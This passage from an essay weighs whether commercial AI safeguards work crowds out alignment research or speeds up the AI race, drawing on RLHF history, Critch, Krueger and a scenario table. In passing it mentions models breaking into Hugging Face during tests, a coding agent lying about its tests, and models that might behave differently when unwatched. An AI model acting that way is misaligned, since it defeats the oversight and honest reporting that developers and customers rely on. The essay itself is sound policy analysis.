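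Practice is also useful only if a company applies it in the right place. OpenAI already had monitors for misconduct but didn't use them on the tests from which its models broke into Hugging Face. Its staff knew how to monitor models, but no rule required them to do so during those tests.

A company under pressure to meet a standard can change the standard instead. The third version of Anthropic's scaling policy distinguishes what the company will do on its own from what it wants required of everyone. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, finds it surprising that Anthropic wouldn't try very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do. That complaint seems fair. A company that misses a standard may learn that standards are negotiable, and it would apply that lesson to misalignment too.

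Bowman himself thinks that substantially superhuman systems, if misaligned, could quickly undermine a company's external safeguards, so developers will need to have fully solved alignment, or something almost as hard, by the time they build such systems. On his account, $t$ could be high for the next few generations of models and then fall sharply. The best reply is that using the earlier models more safely could help people do the alignment research they need for the later ones.

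### Staff whom customers pay for

Another defence of safeguards concerns $d$. Customers want products that don't help criminals or embarrass the buyer, so companies hire people to work on this. Many of those people would never have worked on alignment. For example, a former YouTube policy manager who writes rules for Claude probably wouldn't otherwise have become an interpretability researcher.

Karnofsky's account of the job market also suggests that one team's hiring needn't shrink another's, because the pool of safety workers may be easy to expand. He told Wiblin that working on AI safety once required people to be theorists or policy specialists who could invent their own projects, but that someone with almost any skill could now find something useful to do. His list of 39 projects ranged from building classifiers that block jailbreaks to training deceptive models to study them.

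The argument works better for policy and enforcement staff than for the people Orr was trying to hire. A strong machine-learning engineer who can train a probe to detect weapons questions may well be able to train one to detect deception, so alignment teams compete for the same applicants. New staff also need computing power, and Anthropic has at times wanted more than its suppliers could provide. A well-funded classifier project can therefore still delay an alignment experiment.

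Customers also pay mainly for what they can see. A software company that catches a coding agent lying about its tests will complain, so a lab has a commercial reason to work on that kind of misalignment. The same company cannot tell whether a model would behave differently if it believed nobody was watching. Commercial demand could therefore fund a lot of alignment research and still leave out the part researchers worry about most.

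### Whether safety work speeds up the race

Some critics think product-friendly safety work does harm mainly by making AI systems easier to sell, rather than by displacing other research. In their view, those sales bring in money and lead to dangerous models sooner.

The longest argument of this kind is about RLHF. Paul Christiano and others developed it at OpenAI partly as a step towards harder alignment methods, and it later helped to make ChatGPT. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in early 2023. He thought researchers would struggle with the harder problems until they had implemented basic solutions. He also thought RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed it anyway.

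A commenter disagreed strongly, arguing that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and its less popular predecessors and that ChatGPT had the effect of roughly $10 billion in extra investment in AI. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%, but thought this money did more to speed up AGI than most AI investment, perhaps three to five times as much. A reply defending Christiano's position estimated that, all things considered, OpenAI could have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT.

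They also had something close to a natural experiment. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, appeared in early 2023 and behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If that guess was right, RLHF was worth far more to a product than Christiano had allowed, though two chatbots from different companies differ in many other ways.

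Andrew Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, extended the criticism to nearly all technical safety research. He argued that advances in alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", because companies immediately use better control over a model to ship products and build tools for their own developers. He saw the same problem with interpretability, since developers who understand their models can improve them faster. Critch wanted researchers to think about who would use their ideas and for what, instead of assuming that safety research is always good, but he wasn't telling them to stop.

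One respondent to *Safety isn't safety without a social model* agreed that such work isn't certain to help but argued that making AI more obedient still helps in expectation, even if it speeds up AI development. The respondent added that Critch was drawing out the consequences of his own beliefs about AI, not exposing a mistake in other people's logic. The objection is reasonable, because the harm of losing a month to faster development depends on what people would have done with that month.

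Safeguards affect release dates more directly than RLHF did. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back until protections were ready, so an engineer who improves a filter may bring a launch forward. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, but as it improves, it becomes useful enough to make a lot of money before it becomes trustworthy, and the developer keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk. A good weapons filter could put an agent in that ditch by removing the last obstacle to releasing it, even though nobody has established that the agent is honest.

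On the other hand, a filter doesn't make the underlying model any more capable, and holding back the model's release doesn't stop the company from using it internally. Karnofsky also told Wiblin that if all the people worried about AI stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of others want to win.

If each unit of safeguards speeds up AI enough to cancel $r$ units of alignment work, the net effect becomes $G(t - d - r)$. In the favourable case above, where $t = 0.4$ and $d = 0.25$, an $r$ of 0.15 cancels the whole gain of 6 units. Nobody knows whether $r$ is 0.15 or 0.001. The people arguing about ChatGPT had public investment figures and a famous product to work with, and their estimates still differed severalfold.

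### When the whole budget grows

Displacement can still matter even though labs have been expanding quickly. If a company adds 40 units of safeguards and 20 units of alignment in the same year, its alignment researchers have more than they had the year before, but $d$ compares what they got with what they would have got otherwise. The table shows three possibilities, all with $t = 0.1$ and leaving out any effect on the race.

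| What would have happened without the new safeguards | Alignment growth in that case | Alignment growth with safeguards, plus 4 units from transfer | $d$ | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives part of the safeguards money to alignment | 30 | 24 | 0.25 | −6 |
| The company spends all the safeguards money on other things | 20 | 24 | 0 | +4 |
| The company can't launch its product and has much less to spend | 5 | 24 | −0.375 | +19 |

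The alignment team gets 20 new units in every row, so neither a researcher on the team nor an outsider reading a headcount could tell which row describes the company.

In the last row, safeguards make the product possible and the product funds alignment research, so $d$ is negative. This is the most attractive version of the argument from commercial demand, but the racing argument is also strongest here, because a product that funds 15 more units of alignment work will usually fund a larger training run too.
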